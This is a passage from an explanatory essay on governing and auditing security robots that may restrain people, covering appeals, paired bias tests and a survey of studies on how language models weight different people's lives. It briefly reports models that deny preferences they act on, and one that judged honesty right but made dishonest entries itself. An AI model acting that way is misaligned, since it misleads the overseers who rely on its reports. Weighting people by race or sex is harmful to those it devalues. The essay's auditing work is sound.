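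Within such limits, whoever deploys the robot can make it gentler than the law requires, but not harsher than the law allows. A hospital might rule out holds because many of its patients are confused, while a nightclub might allow them. The deployer can also choose where the robot patrols and whether it stays near a particular client. The manufacturer should set the defaults, since it knows the machine best, and should not let a customer switch off the legal limits.

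The deployer should publish the rules on force, the name of whoever approved them, and the number of times the robot has held someone by mistake. The German commission similarly wanted guidance on programming cars to be published and reviewed by an independent body. Some details can stay secret, such as where the cameras can't see. A may learn from the published rules that the robot won't hold him for shouting, but people can already learn that about human guards from the criminal law.

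Appeals are harder here than they are online, where a platform can restore a deleted post. Nobody can undo a hold, so A's first appeal has to happen while the robot is still holding him. The robot should connect him within seconds to a person who can order it to let go. Afterwards A should get a written reason, the full recording and a review by somebody who doesn't work for the building. If the robot was wrong, the owner should pay him and correct any record that describes him as an attacker. Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation scheme outside the courts for victims of police robots, which would help people who can't afford to sue.

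B also needs a way to complain, because a robot that stood by while A hit her has decided whose harm counts too. The Oversight Board hears both kinds of complaint about online content, but Meta created it and users can't vote its members out. A public body should review complaints about robots that can use physical force on people.

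## Testing whether a system follows the priorities it was given

If a robot restrains a courier who hit a tenant, a paired test can help show whether it was responding to the punch or favouring tenants. The tester shows the robot two versions of the scene that differ in one fact and compares its responses.

### What to swap

The tester keeps the attack the same, including the camera angle and the force of the blow, and changes something about A or B. Then the tester swaps who attacks. If only conduct may lower a person's weight, the results should look like this:

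| Change | Should the response change? |
|---|---|
| Race, nationality or fame of either person | No |
| Sex of either person, with the same build | No |
| B owns the robot | Not in how much force it uses, though it may go to B first if it can reach only one victim |
| A owns the robot | It may need to be surer before holding A, but must not stop B from fighting back |
| B attacks A | Yes, it should hold B |
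| A stops and walks away | Yes, it should let go |
| B has brittle bones | Possibly, because the same punch does more harm |

A robot that never moved would pass the tests in the first two rows, so the tester also needs to include changes that should affect what the robot does. Swapping a male actor for a female one can change body size as well as sex. Using edited video or a simulation avoids this problem.

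A paired test can show that a robot weights two people differently, but not how large the weights are. To measure them, the tester can raise the harm that holding A does to A until the robot switches to the alternative. Suppose the alternative is again to do C 2 units of harm. If the robot switches at 8 units when A is a courier, but at 4 when A is a tenant, it is weighting couriers at 0.25 and tenants at 0.5.

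### A worked example

Suppose a tester makes 400 pairs of clips that differ only in whether the attacker is Black or white. The robot holds the Black attacker in 312 clips (78 per cent) and the white attacker in 284 (71 per cent). If these were two unrelated samples, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 7-point gap would be about 6 points.

Because the clips are paired, the tester can do better. In 352 pairs the robot did the same thing both times. In 38 it held only the Black attacker, and in 10 only the white one. The margin is then

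1.96 × √(38 + 10 − 28²/400) / 400

which is about 3.3 points, so the true gap is probably between 3.7 and 10.3 points. The gap also means that people attacked by white attackers get less protection.

If the 48 mismatched pairs had split evenly, the measured gap would be zero, but the margin would still be 3.4 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,600 pairs. A tester who tries 20 swaps that make no difference should expect about one to fall outside the margin by chance, so any surprising result is worth repeating with new clips.

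### Exchange rates between lives

A lobby robot may use a language model or something similar to make decisions. In September 2026 TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and reports its confidence, so that other software can set a threshold for acting. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) examines gender bias in Jev and five open models of the same kind. The paper reports finding no measurements of bias in the makers' documents that were checked.

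Researchers have tried to infer the weights that language models give to different people, using a method rather like the switching test. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or another number from a second country. From thousands of choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more reliably the model picks it. They then fitted a curve for each group,

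U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of people saved. The exchange rate between two groups comes from the numbers at which their curves give equal utility. If both curves have an a of 1 and the Japanese curve has a b that is 2.3 higher, saving one Japanese person is worth saving ten Americans, because ln(10) is about 2.3.

"Utility Engineering," a 2025 paper, inferred how language models value different people's lives from the choices they made between pairs of outcomes. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The researchers note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

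In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, the blogger Arctotherium (2025) reran the experiment on models available that October. When the question was about saving people from terminal illness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued white people one-eighth as much as Black people, and GPT-5 valued them one-twentieth as much as other groups. Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing everyone equally. But the results depended on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash resembled GPT-5 on terminal illness, yet valued white people about half as much as others when the question was about years of healthy life. To save money, Arctotherium did not let the models reason before answering.

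It would be indefensible for a robot to use such weights, but there are good reasons to doubt that these figures are fixed weights. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the 11 countries from the original experiment. When the response scale had a neutral midpoint, the model chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, its answers produced a ranking of countries.

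This may mean that forcing a choice creates the preference, or that the model has learned to give a polite answer when one is available. A robot that can reach only one of two victims has no neutral option, so the forced answer could be the more relevant one. But the original questions don't say that the people in the other option will die, so they aren't quite questions about whom to rescue.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability in newer models. They gave the choices to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across these five contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. Rankings within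 the category of human life were among the least stable.

That experiment didn't involve an attack, but a shift of that size would matter in the lobby. If a robot weighted A's harm at 0.25 in one context and 2.47 times as much in another, the second weight would be 0.62, above the earlier cut-off of 0.4 for holding A. The change of context alone would then make the robot shove C instead of holding A. Testers should therefore test the robot with the instructions it will have in the building, rather than with a bare question.

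Testers should also record what the system does, because it may not act on the preferences it states. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimates models' utilities for outcomes such as saving people, then makes those outcomes depend on success at other tasks. It reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) presents the same situation both as a judgement about somebody else and as the model's own choice. In one example, the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that a person should make an honest entry, but made the dishonest one itself in 20 of 32 runs. Although this is only one result from a weak model, it shows why a questionnaire isn't enough.

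### Why trolley problems don't settle defence cases

Much of the earlier research used trolley problems, in which someone must choose who dies in an accident. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas to test 19 models in 107 languages. Only three models, all versions of Llama, came fairly close to the human answers. The models whose answers differed most from people's tended to have more extreme preferences for saving women, the young and people of high status. The models tested are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

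*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) describes a more recent test, which concerns deliberate harm. The researchers asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it is acceptable to torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Each model answered each question 50 times, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.22 for torturing a woman and 5.44 for torturing a man. Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.00 and 5.10, a gap that was statistically detectable but probably too small to matter.

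Three models treated women and men identically. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7. All three pass a paired test on sex, although DeepSeek's answer of 7 means that torture is acceptable. A tester therefore has to check whether the answers are right as well as whether they are the same for both sexes.

Results for race have also been uneven. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 decided in favour of Hispanic people at a rate of 9.7 per cent and against them at 25.6 per cent, in dilemmas that didn't spell out the consequences. The margins of error were 2.4 and 4.6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear bias for or against Asian people, with rates of 18.7 per cent in favour and 16.7 per cent against, and margins of 3.1 and 3.9 points.

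None of this shows how a model would treat A and B. The people on a trolley track and the person someone might torture threaten nobody, so they are in C's position, not A's. A model could prefer to save women in an accident but still stop male and female attackers in the same way. It could also value everyone equally in an accident but wrongly refuse to discount a violent attacker's interests.

### Tests with an aggressor and a victim

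*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers wrote 1,298 scenarios in which an aggressor mistreats a victim, then had the aggressor describe the conflict to a model and ask for advice, once as a man and once as a woman. In conflicts between partners, the ten models put the whole blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, and showed women more empathy. In public conflicts, the gap in blame was about 6 points.

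The smaller figure is better evidence of bias about aggressors because only the aggressor's sex changed in the public scenarios. In the partner scenarios, the victim's sex changed too, so either change could have affected the models' answers. Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro, one of the ten models tested, scored all the answers, including its own. The scores also measure wording, so a model that uses sterner language about men might still recommend the same force against both sexes.

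*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) finds that models rate people 0.5 to 1.9 points more moral on a nine-point scale when a description presents them as victims. An attacker who complains to the robot before B does might benefit from this, so testers should also swap who accuses whom while leaving the video unchanged.

The closest test to a real protective decision concerns police dispatch. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models transcripts of emergency calls and asked them to rate how urgently the police should respond on a five-level scale. They used 15 pairs of transcripts, in English and Mandarin, that differed in one detail of sex, race or religious appearance.

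When violence was clearly under way, the detail made almost no difference, with an average gap of 0.015 of a level. In ambiguous calls the average gap was 0.207, and every gap of half a level or more came from these calls. The bias didn't always run in the expected direction. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the urgency by 0.385 of a level when he had left a bag at a subway station. When he was loitering near a monument, the same signs lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating by 1.667 levels. Describing a man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered the average urgency by 0.22 of a level, which could delay help for the caller.

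These results are reassuring about obvious assaults, but less so than they look. The models nearly always gave obvious assaults the same level, so smaller differences may not have shown up on a five-level scale. The callers also said who the attacker was, which a robot has to work out for itself. The race test compared "a Black man" with no description. It had no version with "a white man", so it can't separate the effect of race from the effect of including a description.

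Tests of the lobby robot should include many scenes in which the evidence is close to the threshold for a hold. If the robot listens to people in both English and Mandarin, it needs testing in both, because the average gap for sex was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the gap for race was about half as large.

None of these experiments requires a model to choose how much force to use on an attacker, so they can't measure the discount. A tester would need scenes like the hold and the shove to do that.

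### Checking the system once it is in use

Even a good laboratory test leaves things out. Actors don't hit as hard as real attackers, and they usually stand in good light. Testers can stage a rare event, such as a firefighter breaking down a door, only if they think of it. They may also test the software without the people who can overrule it.

Suppose the software recommends 100 holds on tenants and 100 on couriers, in equally serious incidents. The operators cancel 40 of the holds on tenants and 10 of those on couriers. The software has passed its paired test, but couriers are still held one and a half times as often as tenants. The operators may have recognised tenants who were joking, or they may have trusted tenants more than couriers. To find out, a reviewer needs a log that lists the software's recommendation and the operator's decision separately, along with the recording, the estimated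 probability and the version of the software.

Before the robot may touch anyone, it can run for some months while only logging what it would have done. Reviewers can then edit the people's appearance in the difficult scenes and run those scenes again. This gives them a paired test on real events, which they can repeat after every software update.

Reviewers can find wrongful holds in the logs much more easily than missed attacks. If attacks occur in 1 scene in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged scenes would contain 0.1 attacks on average, even if the robot had missed every attack. Reviewers therefore have to compare the logs with victims' complaints and with police and hospital reports. Simpson and Orosco's analysis of 515,155 police calls, cited by Guey and colleagues, made this kind of check on dispatchers' decisions. It found that dispatchers classified 93 per cent of calls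 about events in progress correctly, but only 83 per cent of other calls.

Error reports need to give rates for each group as well as totals. Suppose a robot wrongly holds 40 people from one group in 50,000 harmless visits, and 15 from another in 5,000. The first group has more wrongful holds, but its rate is 0.8 per 1,000 visits, compared with 3 per 1,000 for the second. With only 15 cases, the second rate could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 4.5, which is still higher than the first group's. The building's operators would need to estimate how many visitors belong to each group, perhaps from a voluntary survey, because having the robot guess everyone's race would create a new privacy problem.

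People who expect nobody to believe them may not complain, so complaints alone would give a distorted picture. The independent review of a hold should therefore happen whether or not anyone complains. Serious cases need a fuller investigation that includes the people and equipment around the software, like the investigation after the false gun alert at Kenwood High School.

A single building will rarely have enough incidents to compare groups, so manufacturers should pool the records from all their robots and let outside auditors see them. The auditors should still look at each building separately, because a good average across 500 lobbies can hide one where the guards cancel every hold on their friends.
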